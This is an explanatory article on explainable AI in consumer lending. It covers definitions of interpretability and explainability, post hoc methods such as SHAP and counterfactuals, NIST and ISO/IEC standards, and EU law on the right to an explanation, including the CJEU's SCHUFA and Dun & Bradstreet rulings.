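# Explainable AI: definitions, regulation and industrial practice

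## What an AI explanation is and who needs one

Explainable AI (XAI) is the effort to give people a usable account of why an AI system produced a particular output, such as a diagnosis, a ranking of job candidates, a chatbot's answer or a refusal of credit. A system is explainable to the extent that someone can account for its outputs in terms that the people asking can understand, so explainability depends on the audience.

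The term "explainable AI" is fairly recent. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) trace it to a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency, but note that MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a component for explaining its advice. MYCIN's designers wrote its rules by hand, so an explanation could consist of the rules that applied to the patient. Most systems that now make decisions about people are built with machine learning, in which a program derives its own rule from past cases. Nobody wrote that rule down, so there is often nothing comparable to show.

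### From features to a decision

Consumer lending is a simple example of the problem. A scoring model takes features, which are measured facts about an applicant such as income, the number of late payments or the share of available credit already in use, and turns them into a single number, the score. The lender decides the application by comparing the score with a cut-off. CFPB's *Sample Form C-3* (2022), a template refusal letter from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, explains to applicants that the system gives each item of information a numerical value, based on the repayment histories of many customers, and that they did not score enough points.

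A high score means a good customer on some scales and a high risk of default on others, but the lender always chooses the cut-off. An explanation that covers only the model leaves this choice out. In the loan scenario of *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under European data protection law, the bank lends when a risk score is below 0.5. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), the limit for a loan is an estimated risk of 25 percent. An applicant with an estimated risk of 40 percent would get the loan under the first limit and be refused under the second.

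Suppose a bank refuses an applicant whose file shows a past delinquency (a debt not paid when due), many recent credit inquiries (lenders asking to see the file, usually because the person has been applying for credit), a short credit history, and high use of available credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses these four factors in a hypothetical model. In that model, the delinquency and the inquiries each count against the applicant independently, while the short history and the high use of credit do so only when they occur together.

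Whether people can see such things by looking at a model depends on the kind of model. The German credit bureau SCHUFA has introduced a score that runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of points for twelve criteria. Its published points for payment problems are 264 for a file with none, 100 for a problem only just settled, 135 a year after settlement and 152 from two years on. While a debt is still outstanding, SCHUFA calculates no score. For inquiries and new contracts involving current accounts and credit cards, it awards 117 points to someone with none in the past twelve months and zero to someone with three or more. A person with the tables can work out the score by hand. Not every lender that buys SCHUFA scores uses this one yet. SCHUFA has said that about 25 percent of its former industry-score customers do, and that it expected about 50 percent to do so by the end of 2026.

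Many newer credit models have no such table. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, explain the difference with an applicant who is using 85 percent of the available credit. On a conventional scorecard, that figure earns the same number of points in a fifteen-year file without a late payment as in a two-year file with recent arrears. A gradient-boosted model adds up the results of many small decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the features. The effect of the 85 percent can change with the rest of the file, so it has no fixed number of points that a table could list.

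Secrecy is a separate obstacle from complexity. The bank's own engineers can print every tree in the model, but they still won't be able to follow it. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cites an estimate that people can keep track of about seven rules or nodes. Deep neural networks have from thousands to billions of parameters, which interact in ways that make it impossible to trace an output back to a few inputs by inspection.

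### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

One response is to use only interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to work through the decision rule directly. If the bank used a points scorecard, a clerk could go through it with the refused applicant and find the lines where the delinquency and the inquiries lowered the score.

The other response keeps the complex model and adds a second procedure that examines the model's behaviour and produces an account of it afterwards, called a post hoc explanation. For the same applicant, the procedure might report that the delinquency lowered the score most, although this is not written anywhere in the model. Some procedures, of which SHAP is the best known, give each feature a number for its contribution. Others look for a change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision, which is called a counterfactual explanation.

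A scorecard shows the rule the bank applied, whereas a post hoc explanation is a claim about another system and may be false. Martens and colleagues give the example of a refusal attributed to employment stability when the model does not use it. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* includes a letter that shows how an explanation can have several layers. A model estimated one applicant's credit risk at 70 percent, SHAP assigned each feature a contribution to that estimate, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, turned those numbers into prose. According to the letter, the length of the requested loan weighed most heavily, followed by the balance of the current account, while the applicant's credit history helped. The study rates the letter as fully faithful, with every value, sign and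 rank correct. This is good evidence that the prose matched the numbers, but it doesn't show whether the numbers described the model well.

Explanations also differ in scale. A local explanation accounts for one output. It might tell the refused applicant that the delinquency and the inquiries led to the refusal. A global explanation accounts for the model's overall behavior. It might tell the applicant that late payments lower scores more than any other feature across the bank's customers. This can be true even if a particular applicant with a spotless payment record is refused for another reason. A scorecard gives both kinds of explanation, since its table describes the model and a person's points show how it scored them.

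Local and global explanations both explain a model, but people often want something else. Martens and colleagues distinguish asking why a system denied someone credit from asking why that person is not creditworthy. A model can predict well from features that tend to accompany trouble with repayment but need not cause it. In the US, under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender whose system scores the age of an applicant's car must disclose that factor if it was a reason for denying credit, even when the applicant cannot see what the car has to do with the loan.

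### Who asks, and for what

The applicant has the most at stake in a lending decision and usually knows the least about it. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the American requirement that lenders give reasons is meant to help applicants improve weak applications and correct errors in the record, and to make lenders less inclined to discriminate. The 1976 legislative history, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, shows that Congress had ordinary cases in mind, such as consumers who learn that the problem was a short residence in the area, a recent change of job or overstretched finances.

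Those purposes call for different information, even for one person. The refused applicant can pay down a card balance and so has some recourse, meaning something to change before applying again. They can do little about a real delinquency except wait. But if the delinquency belongs to somebody else and was added to the file by mistake, it is the most useful thing the bank could mention. Shanklin and colleagues point out that when a notice lists only some of the factors, the applicant has no reason to check the others, even if one of them contains the error. An applicant who wants to contest the refusal, meaning to have it reversed as wrong, may accept every fact in the file but object to the rule itself. To make that objection, they would need to know something about how the bank treats other people.

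The loan officer has to decide whether to rely on the score. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) suggests that an officer checking a recommendation to approve could look at similar applicants whom the bank approved earlier. This comparison would help the officer judge whether the recommendation is sound, but it would be of little help to a refused applicant who wants to know what to change. Officers also have to defend their decisions to others. In *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) say that business users in finance need an explanation they can put in a file note or give to a regulator, and rarely need to know how the model works.

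Engineers need to understand at least part of how a model works. When the model misjudges a case, an engineer wants to find the feature that caused the error, to fix the data or retrain the model. This kind of debugging is currently the main use of technical explanation methods, according to Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*.

Auditors and regulators need to understand more than individual decisions. CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025) reports that regulators want traceable documentation and measures of fairness, while internal auditors compare the automated system with the way human staff would reason. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that supervisors worry a model nobody understands may underprice risk or discriminate unlawfully for a long time before anyone notices. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), using an earlier classification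 of roles, also includes the past borrowers whose repayment records the model learned from, a group that gets little attention. They have no application pending, but the system processes their data too.

These categories overlap in practice. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports an interview study that did not support the assumption of clearly separate groups. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) finds sorting people by role too coarse and suggests considering their knowledge and goals instead. That seems right for lending, where a loan officer who handles a complaint needs the applicant's kind of explanation at some times and the auditor's at others.

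### When the answer suits someone else

Evite and colleagues interviewed twenty finance professionals between April and November 2025. One described showing SHAP plots to colleagues on a bank's business team, who were comfortable with numbers but could not make sense of the plots. They were used to regression coefficients, the fixed weights of a simpler kind of model, so the interviewee ended up sorting the features by hand into those with a linear, an inverse or a complex effect. Another interviewee's system gives the end user a reason such as "no, because your balance is too low" and keeps the technical record for developers and auditors who trace the decision back.

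The refused applicant is worse off than that business team. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring as its example and describes a bank giving customers material meant for developers, such as the model's weights at an aggregate level. Customers cannot easily understand this material, and it may not be faithful to the model, which can make a legal right to an explanation ineffective. Martens and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a rejected applicant receives a list of the hundred most important features when an extra $200 of income would have been enough for approval.

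An explanation that suits the applicant can also be of little use to engineers and auditors. "An extra $200 of income" may be all the applicant wants to hear, but an engineer can do almost nothing with it, and for an auditor it is only one data point. It doesn't show whether the model relies on a feature it should ignore, or whether it refuses one group of people more often than another with the same finances.

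The bank also has its own interests. If it tells an applicant that an income above $3,000 would have meant approval, it discloses part of its lending rule, which it may regard as proprietary. And since a single decision can have several explanations, whoever supplies one has some freedom to choose which to give. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan, but doesn't tell her that the model would also have approved her if she were a man. A test of faithfulness alone would not detect this omission, because the explanation the bank gave was accurate.

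So the word "explanation" can mean a table of points, a plot of contributions, a sentence of advice or a folder of documentation, and an organisation can supply one of these to people who needed another. Nahar and colleagues observe that discussions, requirements and even regulations rarely state the purpose an explanation should serve, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that explainability has no commonly agreed definition. Legislators who require explanations, researchers who design methods for producing them and companies that send them out may therefore not mean the same thing by the word. It is also unclear whether the explanation a refused applicant receives does what its advocates claim.

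## How research, standards and policy define explainability

DARPA announced its Explainable AI programme in 2016. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) counts it as the first research programme on the subject. DARPA wanted models that people could understand and appropriately trust, and that still predicted well. Researchers still disagree about whether a definition of explainability should describe the model or its relation to the person trying to understand it.

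### Interpretability and explainability

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued in 2016 that people used "interpretability" to mean several different things. *Interpretability is not Explainability* (2023) discusses three of them. A model is simulatable if a person can understand all of it at once, as a clerk can with a short scorecard. It is decomposable if each part makes sense by itself. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, which people may understand even when they cannot follow the resulting model. To an engineer, a gradient-boosted credit model is decomposable and algorithmically transparent, but not simulatable.

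Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand, and many later writers borrowed this definition. They acknowledged that explanation itself had no formal definition. *Interpretability is not Explainability* objects that this kind of definition is circular, since it relies on the word that most needs defining.

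Cynthia Rudin (2019) argued that a second model built to explain a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the first everywhere, nobody would need the first. Rudin therefore wanted only interpretable models used for high-stakes decisions. The argument is strong against explanations of a whole model but weaker against a narrow claim about one decision, such as "without the delinquency, we would have approved you", which a bank can check by running the model again with the delinquency removed.

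Other researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" for different properties, and a model can have both. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019) define interpretability as a passive characteristic, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer. They define explainability as an active one, which covers anything a model does to clarify its own workings. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) make a similar distinction in *Get Your Act Together*, using the example of linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A reasonably skilled user can see how such a model forecasts a country's population, so it is interpretable. But the weights would probably mean nothing to a layperson, so the model is not explainable until a further procedure makes them intelligible.

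Usage is not settled, though. Gyevnar and colleagues note that the computer scientist Tim Miller treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Nannini and colleagues define interpretability as a human cognitive ability rather than a property of the model. They also describe a 2021 report on the psychology of explanation for NIST, the US standards agency, in which interpretation mainly serves policymakers and general users, while explanation helps developers with debugging. That is nearly the reverse of Gyevnar and colleagues' usage, in which laypeople are the ones who need explanations. A company's promise of "interpretability" therefore means very little unless the company defines the term.

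### Explanation as an answer to someone's question

In a 2019 review, Miller drew on what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things to each other. Miller described everyday explanation as contrastive, meaning that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. The refused applicant may be asking why the bank did not approve the loan or why it did not offer a smaller one, and the answers can differ. Miller also described explanation as social, because a good explainer picks out a few causes and fits them to what the listener already believes.

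Philosophers have competing theories of explanation. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) starts with Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's 1948 proposal that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. The survey also covers five later theories, and all except causal realism are pragmatic, meaning that what counts as an explanation depends partly on the people involved.

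Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, choose a pragmatic theory in which an explanation answers a spoken or unspoken question in a way that helps someone understand. They think this theory suits the law better than the alternatives because it does not require an answer tailored to each person. For example, the law allows a bank to write for the average customer, and the bank need not use the applicant's native language if another language is legally binding.

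### A definition with blanks to fill in

In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) tried to combine these pieces into one definition. They reviewed 229 papers, found that the definitions differed in a few recurring elements, and discussed them in a workshop with six philosophers and psychologists. Their definition leaves those elements as variables: a system is explainable with respect to one of its aspects, for an addressee in a context, if and only if an explainer gives the addressee information that enables them to understand that aspect in that context.

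The aspect being explained can be the system as a whole, its reasoning, its internal parameters, its intentions, its behaviour, its accuracy, the criteria behind a decision, or the information it has about the user or the world. A bank might tell the refused applicant the criteria behind its decision without mentioning how often its model is wrong. The applicant would need to see the data the bank holds on them to discover a delinquency that belongs to someone else.

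The addressee is whoever receives the explanation. Chazette and colleagues class loan officers as users of a system and loan applicants as affected parties. The context consists of the person, the system, the task and the environment, so time pressure and the stakes can matter. For example, an applicant reading a letter at home has more time to look up a term than an officer with a customer waiting.

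The formula allows any entity to be the explainer, although the intended explainer is usually a system or part of one. Read literally, it would make a bank's system explainable even if the software printed only a score, as long as a clerk could explain the scorecard to the applicant.

The definition depends mostly on the word "understand", which Chazette and colleagues chose partly because researchers can measure understanding with questionnaires and usability tests. The same letter can make a system explainable to one applicant and not to the next, which complicates certification. An earlier definition by Köhl and colleagues partly avoids this problem by referring to any representative of a target group, so a bank could test its letters on a sample of typical applicants.

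*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares Chazette's definition with three others and proposes changes. It adds a goal, such as trust or satisfaction, and requires only that an explanation contribute to understanding, so a partial answer still counts. The final version also requires the information to be "provably correct" and its contribution to be measurable. The paper's examples are a smart coffee machine and a traffic management system. Engineers may have exact models of such systems from which to deduce an explanation, but few post hoc explanations of a credit model would meet the final version's requirements.

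Leue and colleagues concede that an explanation does not strictly have to be correct, but say they include correctness in their definition because false explanations are undesirable. That seems a poor reason, because an inaccurate refusal letter is easier to criticise as a bad explanation than as something that was never an explanation.

### Definitions from standards bodies

The final version of NIST's report on explainable AI, IR 8312 (2021), separates these demands and sets out four principles. A system should supply evidence or reasons for its outcomes and processes (explanation), individual users should be able to understand these explanations (meaningful), and the explanations should correctly reflect how the system produced the output (explanation accuracy). The fourth principle, knowledge limits, is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when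 it has sufficient confidence in its output. None of the research definitions above includes an equivalent requirement. A bank that followed this principle would not use its model to score an applicant whose file was unlike any the model was built to handle.

In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability. It defines the term as the property of an AI system that lets a given human audience "comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" (ISO/IEC, 2025). TS 6254 acknowledges that some circles call this interpretability, and uses "explainability" as an umbrella term so that organisations can apply the guidance to legal requirements that go by either name.

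They do define transparency separately, as communicating appropriate information about a system to its stakeholders. They adapted this definition from an older ISO/IEC standard, published in 2022, which required only that the information be available. They also split the term "black box" in two, which separates secrecy from complexity. A closed box is a system from which outsiders can obtain only the outputs, while an opaque box is one whose criteria nobody can determine from its structure.

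Even "post hoc" has more than one meaning. ISO/IEC uses it for an explanation built by analysing a model after training, while Leue and colleagues use it for any explanation that comes after the event it explains. For example, a refusal letter that a clerk copies from a scorecard is post hoc only in the second sense.

### Coarse notions in policy

Nannini and colleagues reviewed EU, US and UK policy documents from 2018 onwards and found that they often relied on coarse notions of explanation. Many mention explainability without specifying who needs an explanation, what kind they need, or why. In 2019 the EU's expert group on AI used the term "explicability", which covered a system's purpose and capabilities as well as its decisions. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) combined notice and explanation in one principle. The most detailed government guidance, published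 by the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute in 2020, has separate parts for compliance teams, technical teams and managers.

The review attributes the vagueness partly to governments' interest in using explanation to manage risk, and partly to researchers, who had not agreed on what a valid explanation was. It also warns that vague terms let companies choose whatever is easiest to supply. One vague term it cites is "end-users", which can mean the people who operate a system or those who receive its explanations. This confusion has continued since the review, as TS 6254 gives "an end user applying for a loan" as its example of someone who uses an AI system, while Chazette and colleagues treat the loan officer as the user.

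The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not define explainability, and its list of definitions in Article 3 also omits interpretability and transparency. Recital 27, part of the non-binding preamble, mentions explainability as one component of transparency, along with traceability and making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system. ISO/IEC relates the two terms differently, keeping transparency outside explainability. The Act still gives some people a right to an explanation, so courts and standards bodies will have to work out what counts as one.

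Gyevnar and colleagues compared the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act with the computer science literature. Computer scientists usually use "transparency" to mean a property of an algorithm, roughly the same as interpretability. Lawyers use it to mean a property of the interactions between a system, the organisations behind it and the people it affects, and they value it largely because it helps establish who is to blame when something goes wrong.

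A bank can have one kind of transparency without the other. If it uses a simple scorecard but never tells applicants that software scored them, its model is transparent only in the computer scientist's sense. Another bank might keep thorough documentation and logs and inform every applicant, and come close to legal transparency with a model that nobody can understand. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that engineers should not treat the legal requirements as design instructions, and that legislators should not expect explanation methods alone to satisfy those requirements.

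European standards may supply the missing vocabulary. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have a draft on transparency, prEN 18229-2, which is to contain terminology as well as requirements. The listing for their *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as applying to all sectors. They put the companion part on logging out for enquiry in May 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the first harmonised standards are expected in 2026, and the Commission will then review whether to cite them in the EU's Official Journal.

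### Four replies to the refused applicant

If the bank gave the refused applicant its source code, the answer would fail every definition that mentions an audience, including those of NIST, ISO/IEC and Chazette and colleagues, for nearly all applicants. The code may not even contain the lending rule, because it describes how to train and run a model, and what the model learned is stored in separate files. Together, the code and those files could make the model's internals explainable to an engineer.

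A list of feature weights is a harder case. If the model is a scorecard, the list is the decision rule, and Rudin would accept the model as interpretable whether or not the applicant understands the list. Under NIST's principles, the list would be accurate but perhaps not meaningful. Gyevnar and colleagues expect laypeople to learn nothing from weights, which may be too pessimistic, since SCHUFA's published points are also a kind of weight. For a gradient-boosted model, the bank could offer only a post hoc substitute, such as SHAP values.

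If a bank tells an applicant "your file shows a past delinquency", that counts as an explanation under ISO/IEC's definition. Under Chazette and colleagues' definition, it could explain one aspect, the decision, but hardly the reasoning behind it. The statement is true but incomplete if credit inquiries also counted against the applicant. Leue and colleagues' wording allows an incomplete explanation, since it need only contribute to understanding, but the bank would have to prove that the statement is correct.

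Under all of these definitions, a notice that the bank used AI does not explain the refusal. Such a notice is part of transparency as the AI Act's preamble describes it, so a bank that sends one could truthfully call itself more transparent even though the applicant learns nothing about why it refused.

### Where the definitions part

An auditor can inspect a model once and certify it if explainability is a property of the model, but if it is a relation between a system and a person, someone has to test the explanations on people, and test them again when the audience changes. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues that it is a relation, using the example of an object falling off a table. The event is in plain view, but how well observers understand it depends on how much physics they know. ISO/IEC compromises by defining explainability as a property of the system but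 referring to a given audience. The relational view is more useful to the applicant, because a readable scorecard in the bank's files helps them only if somebody can explain it to them.

The definitions also disagree on whether an explanation must give the system's actual reasons. TS 6254 distinguishes a rationale, the information on which the system based its decision, from a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision whether or not the system used it. An explanation may express either one. Suppose the model refused the applicant because of the inquiries, but the bank's letter cites the delinquency, which would have been enough for a refusal. The letter gives a justification, so it counts as an explanation under ISO/IEC's definition. It fails NIST's principle of explanation accuracy because it does not reflect how the system reached the output. The applicant can't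 tell this from the letter, and may spend a year waiting for the delinquency to age while applying for credit elsewhere, which adds more inquiries.

The definitions also differ on whether understanding is enough. TS 6254 notes that an explanation for end users can focus on inputs they control, and can put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. An applicant can follow the advice "Pay down your card balance", for example, without understanding the model. Leue and colleagues treat understanding more broadly, as a set of abilities that range from recognising what an explanation contains to assessing it. Some legal scholars go further. Emre Bayamlıoğlu, cited by Gyevnar and colleagues, puts the right to contest a decision first and values explanations to the extent that they help people use it. On that view, the bank should disclose whatever would let the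 applicant spot a false entry or an unfair rule. But Gyevnar and colleagues point out that people can learn exactly how a system treated them and still have no legal way to act on it.

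## What European Union law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, grants the right to contest an automated decision in one of its articles, but mentions obtaining an explanation of the decision only in its preamble. Scholars disagreed over whether people had a right to an explanation until February 2025, when the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that they do. The AI Act and a directive on consumer credit add other duties, each with its own conditions and starting date.

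### What the GDPR provides

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, those made without meaningful human involvement, that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71, in the preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22(2) allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. Article 22(3) requires a bank that relies on contractual necessity or consent to let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

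Articles 13 to 15 require the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to give people information about that use. Article 13 applies when a bank collects data from the applicant, and Article 14 when it obtains data elsewhere, such as from a credit bureau. Under both, a controller that takes solely automated decisions must disclose this and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and envisaged consequences for the person. Article 15(1)(h) uses the same wording for the right of access, which people exercise by sending the controller a request. The bank must provide the Article 13 information when it collects the data, before any decision, but the applicant can make an access request after a refusal.

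Recital 71 has a longer list of safeguards than Article 22(3), and it includes the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Courts use recitals to interpret the articles of a law, but a recital cannot create an obligation by itself.

### The dispute over a right to an explanation

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to have a particular decision explained. The European Parliament had proposed putting such a right into the article on automated decisions, but the final text left it in the recital, which they thought suggested a deliberate choice. They also argued that a notice under Article 13 or 14 usually comes before the decision, so it can only describe how the system works in general. Since Article 15 has the same wording, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences", they thought it required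 no more. On their reading, the bank would have to tell the refused applicant that its system considers payment history and existing debts, but not why this application failed.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, particularly to exercise their other rights under the GDPR. They also rejected the sharp distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model normally gives the same output for the same inputs, so a full enough explanation of the model, combined with the applicant's data, also explains the applicant's result.

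That second argument works well for a points scorecard but badly for a gradient-boosted model, because almost no applicant could use a full account of one. The argument from purpose is better. An applicant who knows only that the bank considers payment history cannot tell whether somebody else's missed payments caused the refusal, and so has little basis for contesting it. The drafting history supported Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, but the CJEU gives great weight to the purpose of a provision. The court had still to decide who owed the explanation when one company calculates a score and another refuses the loan.

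### When the score is the decision

The CJEU took up that question in the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a person the judgment calls OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to grant access to the data and delete entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information to its business customers, who made the decisions themselves. The data protection authority of the German state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ challenged the authority before the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

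Under SCHUFA's argument, the credit bureau would owe applicants no explanation of their scores because the bank makes the decision. The bank could not explain the scores either, because it generally does not know how the bureau calculated them. The CJEU regarded this as a gap in legal protection and interpreted Article 22 to close it.

The CJEU went through the article's conditions. It held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability, and that SCHUFA's scoring was plainly profiling, which means automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person. As for the effect on the applicant, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score is poor. The CJEU concluded that a bureau's automated score is itself a solely automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate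 a contract, in the wording reproduced by the law firm Michalsons.

A bank that also looks at income, existing customer records and a loan officer's assessment can argue that it does not draw strongly on the score, and a refused applicant has little evidence to dispute this. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case, whether credit scoring came under one of the exceptions, and whether SCHUFA met the GDPR's requirements for lawful automated decisions. The CJEU reported the Wiesbaden court's serious doubts about whether Germany's statute on scoring, which might have served as an exception, was compatible with EU law, but left that question to the German court as well.

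### What the explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (D&B). D&B told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also supplied a score showing that CK had very good credit standing, although the assessment that led to the refusal was the opposite.

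The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The city refused because it considered that D&B had already done enough, even though the company had disclosed nothing more since the judgment. CK appealed to the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked an expert what D&B would have to hand over.

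The expert said D&B would have to disclose the personal data used for each factor, such as date of birth and address, the mathematical formula for the score, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. Together these are close to a scorecard showing the customer's own points. D&B would also have to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU whether Article 15(1)(h) required all this.

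The CJEU started with the word "meaningful". The Dutch version of the GDPR uses a word for "useful", the Romanian uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions emphasise the importance of the information. The English and German terms can refer to how intelligible the information is as well as to its value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They did the same with "logic", which the Czech and Polish versions express with words for "procedure" and "principles". They concluded that the provision covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a controller uses personal data to reach a result.

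The judges then considered the rest of the regulation. Article 12 requires controllers to communicate in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language. Article 22(3) gives people the right to express a view and contest the decision, which they cannot fully exercise without understanding the reasons for it. The judges also cited Recital 71 and held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result.

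So the right covers the particular decision, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had denied, and it comes from a binding article. The Court's reasoning is close to that of Selbst and Powles, since it bases what an explanation must contain on what people need it for. But the Court did not extend the right beyond solely automated decisions.

Under Article 15(1)(h), the bank in the running example must enable the applicant to understand which of their personal data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not concise and intelligible enough, so the bank could not meet this duty by sending its source code or a printout of every decision tree. It also could not refuse by claiming that the model is too complicated to explain, since the judges held that complexity does not relieve a controller of the duty.

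The explanation must also describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". A letter that gives only what ISO/IEC calls a justification, a sufficient reason that the model did not use, would therefore fail the Court's test. This requirement is also a problem for post hoc explanations, which may not match what the model did. The judgment does not mention explanation methods or set an accuracy standard for them.

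### The hint at counterfactuals

For profiling like D&B's, the CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the judges did not use the term.

Such a statement could be very useful to the refused applicant, whose short credit history and high use of credit count against them only in combination. If the bank said it would have approved the loan had the applicant used less of their available credit, the applicant could reduce that use instead of waiting for their credit history to lengthen.

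A bank would take a risk by treating one such sentence as a complete answer. The Court wrote only that the national court "could" accept this kind of information, and it also required that people be able to understand which of their data the controller used. An applicant told only about credit use would have no reason to check the delinquency, which might belong to someone else. A safer answer would list the data used, explain how each item affected the result, and add one or more counterfactuals.

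### Checking the explanation and protecting trade secrets

CK had good reason to want proof, since D&B's account contradicted the refusal. The Vienna court feared that the right would be worthless if controllers could give false information that no one could check. The CJEU addressed this concern only in part. People can use the general right of access in Article 15(1) to check whether their data are correct. D&B also had to give CK access to the profile that the phone operator had received and explain how it had arrived at that result. But the Court did not adopt the expert's proposal to give CK a year of other people's scores for comparison.

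Under the Court's ruling, a controller that believes an explanation would reveal other people's data or trade secrets must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR precludes such a rule because the interests must be weighed case by case.

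Under this procedure, a public body does the checking instead of the applicant. The authority can demand the model, the data and the documentation, and its staff are bound to secrecy, so it can examine material that a bank would not show a customer. But it needs time and technical staff. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for as long as CK did. The CJEU ruled more than five years after CK had won in Austria's Federal Administrative Court, and it sent the case back to Vienna for a decision on what D&B had to provide.

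### Consumer credit

The GDPR's right to an explanation has a large gap. If a loan officer with real authority considers an applicant's automated score and then refuses the loan, the decision is not solely automated, and the applicant may have no claim under Article 15(1)(h). In March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, proposed in draft guidance that for human involvement to be sufficient, reviewers must have real authority to overrule the system and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. An officer who approves whatever the software recommends would not meet this standard.

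For most consumer loans, the EU has since narrowed the gap. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) applies when a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The processing need not be solely automated, so a lender must explain the assessment on request even if an officer took the final decision. The explanation must be clear and comprehensible, and must include the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also express a point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the refusal.

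The lender must provide the explanation, so it must obtain enough information from any bureau whose score it buys. The directive's preamble mentions the main variables as part of the explanation, but the directive does not specify a method or a number of reasons. The lender must also tell a rejected applicant, where applicable, that it used automated processing, that they have a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision. Under the GDPR, by contrast, applicants generally have to ask for an explanation of their own case.

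Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. The rules cover most consumer credit up to 100,000 euros but exclude mortgages. A directive binds governments, which must write it into national law, so an applicant in a dispute with a private bank relies on the national statute. If a government misses the deadline, the applicant generally cannot enforce Article 18(8) directly against the bank.

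### The AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems mainly as products. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. If a software company sells a scoring system to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds and uses its own system is both. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including evaluating people's creditworthiness, but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud.

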